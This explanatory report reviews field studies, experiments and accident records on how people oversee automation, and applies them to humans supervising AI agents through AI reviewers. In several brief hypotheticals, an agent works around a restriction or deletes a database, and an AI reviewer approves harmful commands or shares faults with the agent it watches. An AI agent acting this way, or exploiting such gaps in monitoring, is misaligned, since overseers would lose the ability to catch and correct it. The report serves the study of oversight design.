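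All three failures came from connections between components that the engineers had not known about or had not thought important. The weaknesses had been there for weeks or months. The engineers formed explanations, tested them and dropped them quickly. They relied heavily on basic typed commands and raw logs because the more convenient monitoring tools showed too little of what was happening in the underlying systems. One or two people started on each problem, and others soon joined because they were asked or had noticed the trouble themselves. Colleagues who could not help kept out of the way.

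An overseer who sees AI agents only through an AI reviewer's verdicts is like the second team looking at the supplier's console. The engineers overruled the console because they could also read the logs and knew what a failing queue looked like. To overrule the reviewer, an overseer would need access to the agents' logs and knowledge of what a failing agent looks like. The loss of the monitoring tools is also a reason not to run an AI reviewer on the same services as the agents it watches, since one fault could disable both.

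SNAFUcatchers go further and write that without engineers' constant effort these platforms would stop working, "many in days, most in weeks, all within a year". This is the judgement of people who know the systems well, but nobody has tested it.

### Work as imagined and work as done

Safety researchers use "work as imagined" for the job that procedures and managers describe, and "work as done" for what people actually do. Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) report a measurement of this gap in a NASA study, *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*. Many airports publish standard arrival routes that set out the path, height and speed of a descending aircraft. In an analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 American airports, only 12.4% complied fully, which meant staying within a mile of the route's centreline and within 300 feet of the required heights.

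The tracks do not show why. Some crews were probably avoiding storms, others may have been following a controller's instructions, and carelessness would look the same on the plot. Researchers have to ask crews for their reasons, so Holbrook and colleagues interviewed 21 airline pilots between flights about unexpected events in their routine work. The pilots described predicting when a standard arrival would not work, slowing down to buy time, and listening for stress in a colleague's voice. In one example, a crew hit a bird and reported it on the shared radio frequency. The call took effort and did not benefit the crew, but it warned the aircraft behind. Pilots seldom report such acts to their airlines because they regard them as part of the job.

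*The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj, 2023), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, concludes that pilots know when and how to depart from a checklist that does not fit, and that they solve new problems by trial and error. US regulations allow for this by letting a captain break almost any rule in an emergency that needs immediate action.

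The gap between work as imagined and work as done can also make a system less safe. Many AI policies assume that a person weighs each risky action, but Trębacz and colleagues describe users who approve commands they do not understand or turn the checks off. A developer that wants to know what it would lose by automating review therefore has to watch its reviewers at work, because its written procedures may leave out useful things they do and include careful checks they do not make.

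### What the adaptations consisted of

The same few acts recur in hospitals, software companies and cockpits. Most of them have a counterpart in the oversight of AI agents.

| Act | Example from the field | Counterpart in overseeing AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a weak signal | Engineers suspected a queue that its console showed as healthy (SNAFUcatchers) | Sensing that a run looks odd when no alarm has sounded |
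| Reinterpreting the situation | Engineers stopped blaming a slow server and looked downstream (SNAFUcatchers) | Seeing that an apparent bug is an agent working around a restriction |
| Borrowing resources | Ward nurses staffed an area for boarders in the emergency department (Stephens and colleagues) | Bringing in reviewers from another team |
| Sacrificing a lesser goal | Staff treated only life-threatening illness (Nemeth and colleagues) | Stopping useful work to contain a suspected problem |
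| Bending a rule | An emergency department relaxed its discharge standards for psychiatric patients at weekends (Stephens and colleagues) | Refusing an action that the policy allows |
| Calling the right colleague | Responders recruited other experts (SNAFUcatchers) | Finding the person who knows the affected system |

How much an overseer needs each act depends on the job. Somebody approving single commands mainly has to notice that something is off and understand what it means, while somebody monitoring hundreds of agents, or investigating why one deleted a database, needs nearly every act on the list. Borrowing can require ingenuity. *Resilience and Resilience Engineering in Health Care*, by Fairbanks, Wears and colleagues, recounts how operators during the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster powered control-room instruments with batteries from vehicles around the site.

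Sacrificing a goal takes authority as well as judgement. SNAFUcatchers point out that people criticise these sacrifices most readily when they succeed, because the disaster never happens and people see only what was given up. Someone who halts a company's agents for an afternoon on a suspicion would face the same criticism, and Woods expects that kind of blame to discourage initiative.

Bending rules is the one frontline practice that seems doubtful for AI oversight. An overseer who blocks something the rules permit usually causes some delay, but one who permits something the rules forbid, perhaps because an agent gave a persuasive reason, may allow the harm the rule was meant to prevent. Hospital staff often have to risk breaking a rule because a patient may die if they follow it. Overseers of AI agents can usually wait safely, so they need the freedom to be stricter than the policy much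 more than the freedom to be laxer.

None of these studies tested whether a machine could do what the workers did. The engineers at the 2017 workshop said their chat bots neither helped nor hindered them, but those bots were far simpler than today's language models.

### NASA's calculation

Field studies describe single episodes, and NASA researchers have tried to suggest how large the total might be. NASA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024) presents the attempt as a thought exercise. From 2007 to 2016, jets worldwide made about 244 million departures and had 388 accidents, or one accident for every 629,000 flights. Analyses of accidents implicate human error in up to 80% of them. Meanwhile, observers who rode along on ordinary flights found that pilots dealt with an aircraft malfunction on about 20% of them. The rest is arithmetic:

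- Flights on which pilots managed a malfunction: 244 million × 0.20 = 48.8 million
- Accidents involving human error: 388 × 0.80 ≈ 310
- Interventions per accident involving human error: 48.8 million ÷ 310 ≈ 157,000

The calculation is a fair answer to the claim that the 80% proves aircraft would be safer without pilots, because that figure leaves out the accidents pilots prevent. But the 157,000 interventions do not measure prevented accidents either. Many malfunctions are minor, and for many others the crew follows a checklist, which a computer might do just as well. The comparison is also lopsided, because it counts every intervention but leaves out the many pilot errors that did not end in an accident.

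Let *p* be the share of pilot interventions that prevented an accident, and let *f* be the share of those accidents that an automatic system would fail to prevent. Replacing pilots would then add 48.8 million × *p* × *f* accidents over the ten years. It would remove at most the 310 accidents that involved human error, assuming the automatic system introduced no new kinds of accident.

If one intervention in a thousand was vital, pilots prevented 48,800 accidents, and the machine would have to handle more than 99.3% of those cases to reduce accidents overall. If only one in 100,000 was vital, pilots prevented 488, and the machine would have to handle little more than a third of them. NASA's figures include neither *p* nor *f*, so they are compatible with both conclusions. The same two unknowns prevent any similar claim about people who oversee AI.

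The article appeared in the magazine of the Air Line Pilots Association, a union that campaigns against reducing the number of pilots in the cockpit. This does not affect the arithmetic, but it may help explain the article's summary of the result, that "pilots cause safety every day".

### Few sites, and observers who expected adaptation

The hospital and software studies come from a handful of workplaces, and the people who ran them were mostly looking for adaptation. Woods co-wrote both the emergency department account and the study of bed strategies, and the university team at the software workshop came from Ohio State, where he worked. An unskilled observer would probably have missed most of what these researchers saw, but their findings are not an independent check on the theory. Woods and Hollnagel also advise observers to look at situations near saturation, where adaptation is easiest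 to see. This is a sensible way to discover how people adapt, but it doesn't show how often they need to.

Most of the cases are also successes. Holbrook and colleagues recall the statistician Abraham Wald, who realised during the Second World War that the bullet holes on returning bombers marked the places where a plane could survive a hit, because planes hit elsewhere had not come back. They use the story to argue against learning only from accidents, but it is an equally good argument against learning only from rescues. The teams at the software workshop presented failures they had contained. Sarter and colleagues chose fourteen accidents because the crews had prevented the worst outcome. They also compared five cases in which both engines failed and the outcomes differed, a step towards the comparison missing from the other studies. No hospital study compared a department that improvised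 with a similar one that did not.

Some of the workarounds observers saw were harmful. In the full hospitals that Cook and Rasmussen describe, staff protected their own units by overstating how sick their patients were or claiming an empty bed was still being cleaned. Others kept a recovered patient in intensive care to hold the bed for someone they expected later. Each trick helped one unit but kept the whole hospital full for longer. Stephens and colleagues found intensive care units putting off emergency patients until tests or treatments were complete, although other research links such delays to worse outcomes for the critically ill. But one emergency department moved its boarders into the wards' hallways without asking the wards, and a study of the practice found that patients did no worse.

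Workarounds can also use up a safety margin without anyone deciding to. In Jens Rasmussen's model, managers push to cut costs and staff push to cut their workload, and both pressures move an organisation closer to the point where accidents happen. Because nobody knows exactly where that point is until an accident occurs, the organisation sets itself a margin, crosses it now and then without harm, and gradually comes to treat crossing it as normal. Starting surgery before a bed is free seems to be an example.

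Skilled adaptation can also hide the danger. Psych Safety's *Resilience and Precarious Success* summarises Patterson and Wears's case study of one pharmacist, in which staff coped so well that the pharmacy's leaders could not see how close it was to its limit.

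## Experiments and clinical studies on people who work beside automation

Field studies rarely include a comparison group, but in an experiment researchers can give similar people different amounts of automation, make something go wrong and see who copes. Experiments are therefore the best test of the second claim, that people need practice, current knowledge, spare time and authority to handle the unexpected, and the third, that automation takes these away. Most of this research concerns practice and current knowledge, and much less of it concerns authority.

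### The lumberjack effect

Many psychologists who study automation expect a trade-off, which they call the lumberjack effect after the saying that the higher a tree is, the harder it falls. More automation should improve results and lighten people's workload while the machine works, but make people perform worse when it fails, because they know less about what is going on. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend this idea in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They had tested it in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments.

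To compare machines as different as drone controls and air traffic displays, the researchers divided mental work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine counts as more automated if it does more of the work within a stage or also takes over later stages. Medical software, for example, might highlight a symptom, suggest a diagnosis, recommend a treatment or run the infusion pump.

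For each experiment, they ranked the versions of the machine from least to most automated and compared that ranking with a ranking of people's results. They measured the agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they are unrelated.

| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
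| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

Both sides of the trade-off appeared, but the benefit was more consistent than the harm. Awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, stayed the same in four and rose in two. Tau also measures only how consistently results get better or worse, not by how much, so a slight loss and a severe one count the same if both are statistically significant.

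The harm seemed greatest when machines went from analysing information to choosing actions. In the six experiments that compared these two kinds of machine, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The proposed explanation is that people who choose actions themselves have to think about the situation, which better prepares them to take over.

This is plausible, but the −0.90 is weaker evidence for a design rule than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. Their taus were −0.82 and −1, and members of the same research group ran both.

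The same distinction applies in AI oversight between a tool that searches conversations for likely failures and a classifier that allows or blocks an agent's commands. If the finding holds, people who use the classifier will be less ready to take over than people who use the search tool, even if the two tools are equally accurate.

Most of the experiments used students, and they knew they had to take over after the automation broke down. An AI reviewer that wrongly approves a harmful command doesn't alert anyone to take over.

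### Professionals in a nuclear control room

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the same trade-off among professionals. Licensed crews tested a nuclear power plant's pressure relief system in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the plant's whole control room. They ran the test either by hand or with software that automated the procedure to one of three degrees. During the test, a relief valve stuck open and the crew had to respond.

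With more automation, the crews became more aware of the situation and handled the failure no worse. The automation did not have the expected effect on their workload. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple laboratory tasks to complex work.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested the lumberjack effect, because a valve had failed rather than the automation. Software that helps people manage faults may well help them manage a stuck valve. A proper test would have the software suggest a wrong step, or stop working when the crew needed it.

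This is their best objection, but it is not decisive. The stuck valve also stopped the software, because the conditions for its next step were not met. Automation often fails this way in practice, when every part works as designed but the system was not designed for the situation. But the crews could see that the software had stopped, so the experiment did not show how they would have coped with a wrong instruction presented as certain.

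The measure of awareness is also questionable. After each scenario, operators rated how important various readings had been, and the researchers compared their ratings with experts' ratings. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open, which is what someone taking over needs to know. As automation increased, the operators themselves reported more of the difficulties that the lumberjack effect predicts. Wickens and colleagues thought these self-ratings deserved more weight than they got. Jamieson and Skraaning have since answered that such self-ratings might only reflect unfamiliarity with new software.

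Wickens and colleagues also objected that eight crews may be too few to reveal a real difference, and that the study tested only half of the trade-off because it did not measure routine performance. An analysis with two more scenarios from the same series of experiments had much more statistical power and again found no effect on response time or performance, which makes the small sample a less convincing explanation for the null result.

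This dispute over method reflects a disagreement about what laboratory results can predict. In an earlier exchange with another researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so researchers should study them directly instead of deducing their behaviour from simple tasks. Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, also studied a complex task, rail signalling. They found that people reported less workload with more automation, both in normal running and during disruption, and that performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation. But the automation was working during these disruptions, so the study did not test how well people control a railway when the automation itself goes wrong.

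These results are consistent with each other if automation helps people handle problems elsewhere in the system but leaves them poorly prepared to respond when the automation itself is wrong. A programmer might handle a broken server with an AI agent's help and still fail to notice that the AI reviewer has approved the deletion of a database.

### What pilots kept and what they lost

These experiments mostly concern what people know at the moment of a failure. Skill changes more slowly, and airline pilots are a good group for studying it because many have supervised automation for years. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, in a simulator at a NASA research centre. The researchers took away different parts of the automation, graded the flying, and asked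 the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight.

The pilots still flew well by hand. They flew arrivals on autopilot, by hand with a flight director (a display that shows the pilot how to steer), and by hand using only the basic instruments. Across all three conditions, they left the assigned course once in 144 opportunities. They missed assigned speeds and altitudes more often when flying by hand, but the differences were not statistically significant. Only two of the 16 said they practised even sometimes with both the autopilot and the flight director off.

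The only significant difference came during the missed approach, a busy phase in which the pilot abandons a landing and climbs away. Pilots who steered by hand with the flight director strayed from the assigned speed more often than pilots who used only the basic instruments.

The pilots did much worse at navigation. Normally a flight management computer tracks the aircraft's position and guides it along the planned route. When the pilots had to navigate with older radio equipment, all but one tuned it correctly, but they had trouble working out where they were and what came next. Seven misjudged where to abandon the approach by two nautical miles or more. Three descended below the published minimum height, and six then failed to fly the published heading. Only one pilot completed the exercise without such an error.

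Casner and colleagues also gave the pilots false instrument readings after secretly disabling the system that would have warned them. When the altimeter lagged, every pilot said that something was wrong. Five did not check the other altimeters, which were working, and left their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 of the 16 flew on until the stall warning went off, and one set it off 13 times.

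So the pilots were still good at noticing trouble but less good at diagnosing it. The software engineers in the field studies needed both abilities. An overseer of AI agents with the same skills as the pilots might notice that a run looked odd, then accept the AI reviewer's explanation without checking it.

The pilots also reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20% of the time on autopilot and about 7% of the time when flying by hand on basic instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off the stall warning more often (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots lose their mental skills if they leave the automation to run instead of following it closely. The correlations would also appear if some pilots were less attentive in every situation.

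The study cannot show that these pilots had got worse, because it had a single test and no earlier baseline. A decline would fit a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch and colleagues, who trained pilots on instruments, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. Those pilots' hand-eye skills lasted well, but their memory for procedures and other mental skills had declined significantly.

Practice may also explain part of the gap. Eleven of Casner's pilots flew without the autopilot at least sometimes, but none practised the old method of navigation. This supports the claim that skill depends on practice more than it supports a general rule about manual and cognitive skills.

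Training did not always help. Pilots who had at least sometimes practised handling puzzling instrument readings in their airline's refresher courses did no better with the false readings than other pilots. Casner and colleagues suspect that the courses cover a few familiar failures and do not teach pilots to deal with abnormal events in general.

### Learning beside an AI assistant

All of these pilots had learned to fly by hand first, and Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for pilots trained differently. Bainbridge raised the same concern about plant operators who had never run a plant by hand. Many programmers are now in this position because they learn new tools with an AI assistant's help from the start.

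In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them knew. Half, chosen at random, had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write correct code for both tasks. The other half worked from documentation and web searches. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and understanding the library's concepts. Shen and Tamkin tested these skills because people need them to check code that an AI has written.

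The AI group averaged about half marks and the control group about two-thirds. Shen and Tamkin put the gap at 17%, which is large for an experiment of this size and unlikely to be chance (p = 0.010). According to The Decoder, the AI group took about 23 minutes and the control group about 25, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some participants spent more than 30% of the available time writing questions to the assistant. The control group ran into errors and had to fix them alone, which is probably why they learned more.

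Shen and Tamkin watched every screen recording and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

| How participants used the assistant | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about the code | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 65% | 22 minutes |
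| Had it write all the code | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began alone and handed over more as they went | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 24% | 31 minutes |

The participants who scored 86% and those who scored 39% all let the AI write the code, but the higher scorers then spent a few minutes making sure they understood it. This suggests that people can delegate the coding and still learn enough to judge the result, which would be good for oversight. But the groups were very small, with about 26 people divided among six patterns, and people chose their own approach. The more curious or capable participants may have asked more questions and would have scored higher anyway.

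Anthropic, where Shen and Tamkin did the research, describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. The results therefore apply as much to experienced programmers using an unfamiliar tool as to beginners.

The trial lasted little more than an hour, and participants took the quiz immediately. The trial measured a failure to acquire skill, not the loss of existing skill, and it cannot show whether the AI group would have caught up after a month. Current coding agents also do much more than the chat assistant used in the trial. A programmer can now finish a task without reading any of the code, so learning may suffer more today, though the trial did not test this.

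In two studies cited by Shen and Tamkin, people's gains disappeared when they no longer had AI. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, generative AI improved people's writing on one task but not on the next one, which they did alone. Wiles and colleagues compared AI to an exoskeleton for consultants doing data science, who could do more technical work with it but not after it was gone. People in both studies failed to gain a lasting skill, which is a milder result than losing one.

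### Fewer readers and more cancers found

Breast screening offers a test of whether supervised machines always make the combined system worse. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram because one reader misses too much. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women either to this double reading or to reading with AI. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Examinations scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the software also gave the radiologists decision support.

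An interim analysis covered the first 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives detection rates of 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, gives detection rates of 6.4 and 5.0 in the later analysis, a 29% increase with AI. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. Removing every second reading would have cut the workload by about half, so most women in the AI group had only one human reader.

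Some cancers would never have caused harm, so finding more of them is not always a benefit. Most of the additional cancers were invasive but small and had not reached the lymph nodes, which suggests that finding them early was useful. Interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds, are a better measure of what the readers missed. In results published in 2026, their rate was 12% lower with AI. That difference could be due to chance, but the researchers had designed the trial to show that AI-supported reading was no worse, and it did.

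Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it (sensitivity), and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups (specificity). Screening with AI therefore missed about a quarter fewer cancers, while radiologists did little more than half as much reading.

This is strong evidence against any general claim that taking people out of a checking process makes it less safe. But the trial did not test the radiologists without the software. They had presumably learned to read mammograms before they began using it, and they may now get less practice because they read fewer. The results don't show how well radiologists trained alongside the software will read mammograms in ten years.

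AI can also check mammograms without replacing a radiologist. In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's results, and the AI acted as an independent third reader. Examinations it scored above a set risk level went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged them. This arrangement saves no reading time, but it keeps the radiologists in practice and their readings independent of the AI.

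### Colonoscopy without the AI

The best-known evidence that AI can weaken experienced specialists' skills comes from a study of Polish endoscopists. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) covers four centres that began using AI at the end of 2021 to mark possible polyps on the screen during colonoscopies. The centres still did some colonoscopies without AI, and the researchers compared these with colonoscopies from the three months before it was introduced.

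The researchers counted how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a benign growth that can turn into cancer. Before they began using AI, doctors found at least one in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when working without AI, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of those 648 patients, 39 more than they did.

Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If the AI caused the decline, a few months of occasional use was enough to affect doctors who had practised for years.

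The before-and-after design leaves the cause of the decline uncertain, because other changes over the same months, such as busier schedules or patients with fewer adenomas, could also have lowered detection. The researchers still found a decline after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for factors they had not measured. A randomised trial could have estimated what detection would have been without the software by keeping some endoscopists away from AI and following both groups.

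"Deskilling" may also be the wrong word, since three months is a short time in which to forget how to recognise a polyp. The doctors may have become used to the software's prompts and searched less carefully when it was off, a habit that might disappear after a few weeks without AI. Patients examined in the meantime would be just as badly off, but the remedy would be different. Repeated tests over a longer period could distinguish lost skill from reduced attention.

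The study is therefore a serious reason to worry about how people perform without help, but weak evidence that they lose their skills permanently. It shares one finding with the work of Casner and colleagues, which is that long experience did not protect every skill people needed to do the job without help.

### With the machine on and with it off

The Swedish and Polish results are compatible because MASAI measured how doctors performed with AI, while the Polish study measured how they performed without it. AI can improve the work people do with it and still weaken the work they do alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists colonoscopy and breast screening as the areas with the strongest evidence that AI helps. Which result matters more depends on how often the AI will be unavailable or wrong, and on whether anyone will know when it is.

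Breast screening is also a favourable case for automation. Radiologists look for one disease in a standard kind of image, and the task changes slowly. Researchers know the main types of error and can measure them. A missed cancer often shows up within a couple of years, so screening programmes can check what their radiologists overlooked. In the MASAI trial, at least one radiologist still read every examination.

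Colonoscopy shares most of these features. Its target is well known, and a doctor still carries out every examination. If the AI caused the fall in detection in Poland, a stable task and a doctor performing it were not enough to protect unaided performance. Feedback may also matter, since endoscopists seldom learn about a particular polyp they missed.

Oversight of AI agents has few of these advantages. Developers replace the agents every few months, and new versions may fail in new ways. People may never discover that the AI reviewer approved a harmful command, particularly if the damage is subtle. Often no person reviews the agent's actions either, whereas MASAI kept a person on every case. The trial is good evidence for letting AI direct people's attention and take over a second check, but much weaker evidence for letting AI decide alone.

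None of this research tests how people or machines handle an event that nobody foresaw, because experimenters have to invent the failures they use. The false instrument readings surprised Casner's pilots, but aviation has known about such faults for decades. The nuclear crews met a stuck valve in every scenario. A closer test would follow two groups of overseers with different amounts of practice until real failures occurred that neither the researchers nor the developers had planned. Such failures are rare, so the study would need many overseers and a long time.

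*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of the software used in MASAI. The older version gave its highest risk score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. For interval cancers, which screening had not found, the figure barely changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%, partly because some interval cancers are not visible at the time of screening, so no reader could have caught them.

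Even so, both versions gave their highest score to nearly half of the cancers that screening had missed, which suggests that software can pick out many cases people miss. But the newer version improved only on cancers that screening had already caught. An AI reviewer could likewise improve on known failures without improving on the ones people overlook.

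## Accident and incident records

Accident records describe real failures rather than ones staged for an experiment. Investigators often reconstruct these failures minute by minute, including what the automation did and how people responded. But events are recorded only if somebody thinks they are worth reporting, which distorts many of the statistics based on these records.

### Automation that watches automation

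Airliners have long carried systems that monitor other systems. They compare sensors, warn of a stall or take over when another computer drops out, and are the closest equivalent to an AI reviewer in older accident records. *How Automation Behaviors Helped and Hindered Abnormal Operations* (Rayo et al., 2025) re-analysed eighteen aviation incidents and accidents. It traced how mismatches developed between what the people were doing, what the machines were doing and the actual situation, and how they were resolved. Woods summarises the findings in the slides on misbehaving AI agents.

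When one of the safeguards missed a fault, the crew took longer to work out what was wrong or looked in the wrong place. False alarms could prompt the crew to do something harmful. Some systems also hid another system's misbehaviour by compensating for it, as Bainbridge had warned in 1983, and by the time the crew noticed, the aircraft could be harder to recover. Others counteracted or overruled the crew's attempts to fix the problem.

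Rayo and colleagues also found that faults spread through connections between systems. Bad data in a system that only informs the pilots could reach one that moves the controls. Components installed as independent backups could behave like a single part because of a link hidden by the complexity of the whole system. An AI reviewer may have a similar link to the agent it checks if both run on the same model, or if the reviewer's only information is what the agent wrote in its log.

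Crews played a central part in resolving these events, mostly by reconfiguring the automation, for example by turning a system off or changing its mode. To do this they had to know which system controlled what, which was not always clear in the cockpit. The automation could change mode without announcing it, and could hand control to the pilots late and abruptly. The misbehaviour could also speed events up, sometimes during an already busy phase of flight.

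One of the study's themes is that people need more information when they monitor automation that monitors other automation. A programmer who oversees a coding agent through an AI reviewer has to follow what the agent is doing, what the reviewer has concluded, and what evidence the reviewer had, so a screen that shows only "approved" is not enough.

Eighteen cases can show that these failures happen, but not how often. Rayo is also a colleague of Woods at Ohio State, so the study comes from the same school of research as much of the fieldwork on hospitals and software companies.

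### The same fault on two flights

The loss of a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX in October 2018 shows that a crew can rescue an aircraft by reconfiguring its automation, but can also easily fail to. Boeing had added software called MCAS to make the new model handle like the older 737. If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time, and Boeing had not described the software in the pilots' manuals.

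On the evening of 28 October, the aircraft left Bali for Jakarta with a newly fitted sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The captain's control column began to shake at lift-off, warning of a stall, though the aircraft was not stalling. The captain compared the instruments, concluded that those on the left side were wrong, and handed control to the first officer, whose instruments were right. Then MCAS began to push the nose down. The captain noticed the movement and switched off the electric motor that drives the stabiliser. When the captain switched it back on, the problem returned, so the crew turned it off again and adjusted the stabiliser with a hand wheel for the rest of the flight. An off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit reportedly helped find the solution.

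After landing, the captain reported the instrument warnings to maintenance but didn't mention the shaking column or that the crew had used the switches. Mechanics worked on the reported faults and released the aircraft. A different crew took off in it the next morning and got the same false stall warning, and MCAS again pushed the nose down. This captain countered MCAS more than twenty times without turning off the motor, then passed control to the first officer, whose corrections were weaker. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

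The first crew adapted in the way Woods says front-line workers do. They had never heard of MCAS, yet they worked out enough about its behaviour to disable it. The second crew also had two trained pilots and the same switches within reach, but they did not save the aircraft. Replacing a human overseer with a machine removes a chance of rescue, though in this case rescue was far from certain.

The first crew's success also helped hide the danger, because the aircraft arrived safely and the report omitted the most alarming facts. A fuller report might have kept the aircraft on the ground. If a programmer stops a misbehaving agent, restarts it and tells nobody, the next person to use that agent is in much the same position as the second crew.

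### Software incidents that people had to resolve

Software companies publish many more incident reports than airlines have accidents, and researchers can count what happened in them. The VOID is a public collection of more than 10,000 such reports. For a study presented in *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software* (Nash, 2024), researchers searched it for words such as "automated", "load balancer" and "self-healing". They found 459 reports and, after a first round of reading, kept 189 for analysis. For each incident, they noted whether the automation had detected the problem, contributed to it, helped to solve it or hindered the repair, and whether people had stepped in.

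People had to intervene in 75% of the 189 incidents, or about 142. Nash concludes that human intervention remains essential and that automation can unexpectedly make an incident worse.

The 75% figure almost certainly overestimates how often automation needs help. When a program restarts a crashed server and customers notice nothing, nobody has a reason to write a report. Suppose 10,000 faults occur in a year, and automation fixes 9,900 of them alone and leaves 100 for people. If companies write reports on 60 of those 100 but on only 20 of the 9,900, people intervened in 60 of the 80 reported incidents, or 75%, although automation needed help with only 1% of all faults.

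The true share of faults that needed people depends on how much more likely companies are to report those faults than ones that automation fixed. Let *k* be the ratio of the two reporting rates. The reported share of 75% corresponds to odds of three to one, so the true odds are 3/*k*. The true share would be 75% if *k* were 1, about 23% if it were 10, and about 1% if it were 300. Nobody has measured *k*, but it is surely well above 1.

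A smaller bias works in the opposite direction. InfoQ noted in its coverage of an earlier VOID report that the collection has few near misses, which it defines as incidents that had no noticeable effect on customers but still required somebody to intervene. Their scarcity makes human intervention look rarer than it was. In most large systems, though, automation probably fixes many more faults than people catch before customers notice.

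The figure also gives every intervention equal weight, whether an engineer pressed a restart button or spent a night working out a fault that nobody had seen before. An AI agent could take over the first job more easily than the second. Most of the automation in these reports followed fixed rules. The study is good evidence that such automation leaves some incidents for people to resolve, but it did not test whether a language model could resolve them.

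### The Amazon outage of October 2025

A large outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, shows in more detail what people were needed for. On 20 October 2025, a fault in AWS's Northern Virginia region disrupted many of its customers' websites and apps. Woods's slides use the outage as the standard example of one breakdown taking down services that seem unrelated. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes what happened.

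The trouble began in DynamoDB, a database service on which many other AWS services depend. Programs find the database through DNS, the internet's system for turning names into numerical addresses. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, and they change constantly as machines join, fail or fill up, so software keeps them current. A program called the Planner regularly produces a new plan for which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans, running independently in different locations so that the others can continue if one fails.

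Late on 19 October, Pacific time, one Enactor was running unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, and it did not check again. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them. The slow Enactor then overwrote that newer plan with its old one. The second Enactor was deleting out-of-date plans at that moment, as it was supposed to, and it deleted the old plan that had just come into use. This removed every address for the regional database and left the system in a state that none of the Enactors could repair.

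Every component followed its instructions. The fault could not have happened with a single Enactor, and Amazon had more than one only to make the system more reliable. Rayo and colleagues describe a similar problem in aircraft, where links between systems can defeat the redundancy engineers designed.

Amazon's engineers traced the outage to DNS within fifty minutes and had restored all the records by 2:25 a.m. That ended the original fault, but the fault had already caused two others.

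| Pacific time | What the automation did | What engineers did by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. to 2:25 a.m. | Deleted the database's addresses and could not restore them | Found the cause, repaired internal tools and restored the records |
| 2:25 a.m. to 5:28 a.m. | Tried to re-register a very large number of servers and could not keep up | Limited incoming work and restarted selected machines |
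| 5:30 a.m. to 2:09 p.m. | Took working machines out of service after misleading health checks | Turned off the automatic removal, then turned it on again once the servers had recovered |

In the second of these episodes, a program that manages servers had to renew each server's registration. It had so many to renew that registrations expired before it could finish them, and each expired attempt went back into the queue. Woods and Branlat call this pattern decompensation. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from it. Engineers tried several remedies before they began limiting new requests and restarting machines at 4:14 a.m., which cleared the queues.

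The health checks are the closest parallel to an AI reviewer. A separate system tests whether machines are working and removes those that fail. That morning, new servers were going into service before their network connections were ready, so healthy machines alternately failed and passed the test. The repeated changes overloaded the checking system, which triggered another safeguard that removed capacity on a larger scale. Amazon's monitoring software detected the problem at 6:52 a.m., and engineers fixed it by turning off the automatic removal at 9:36, almost three hours later.

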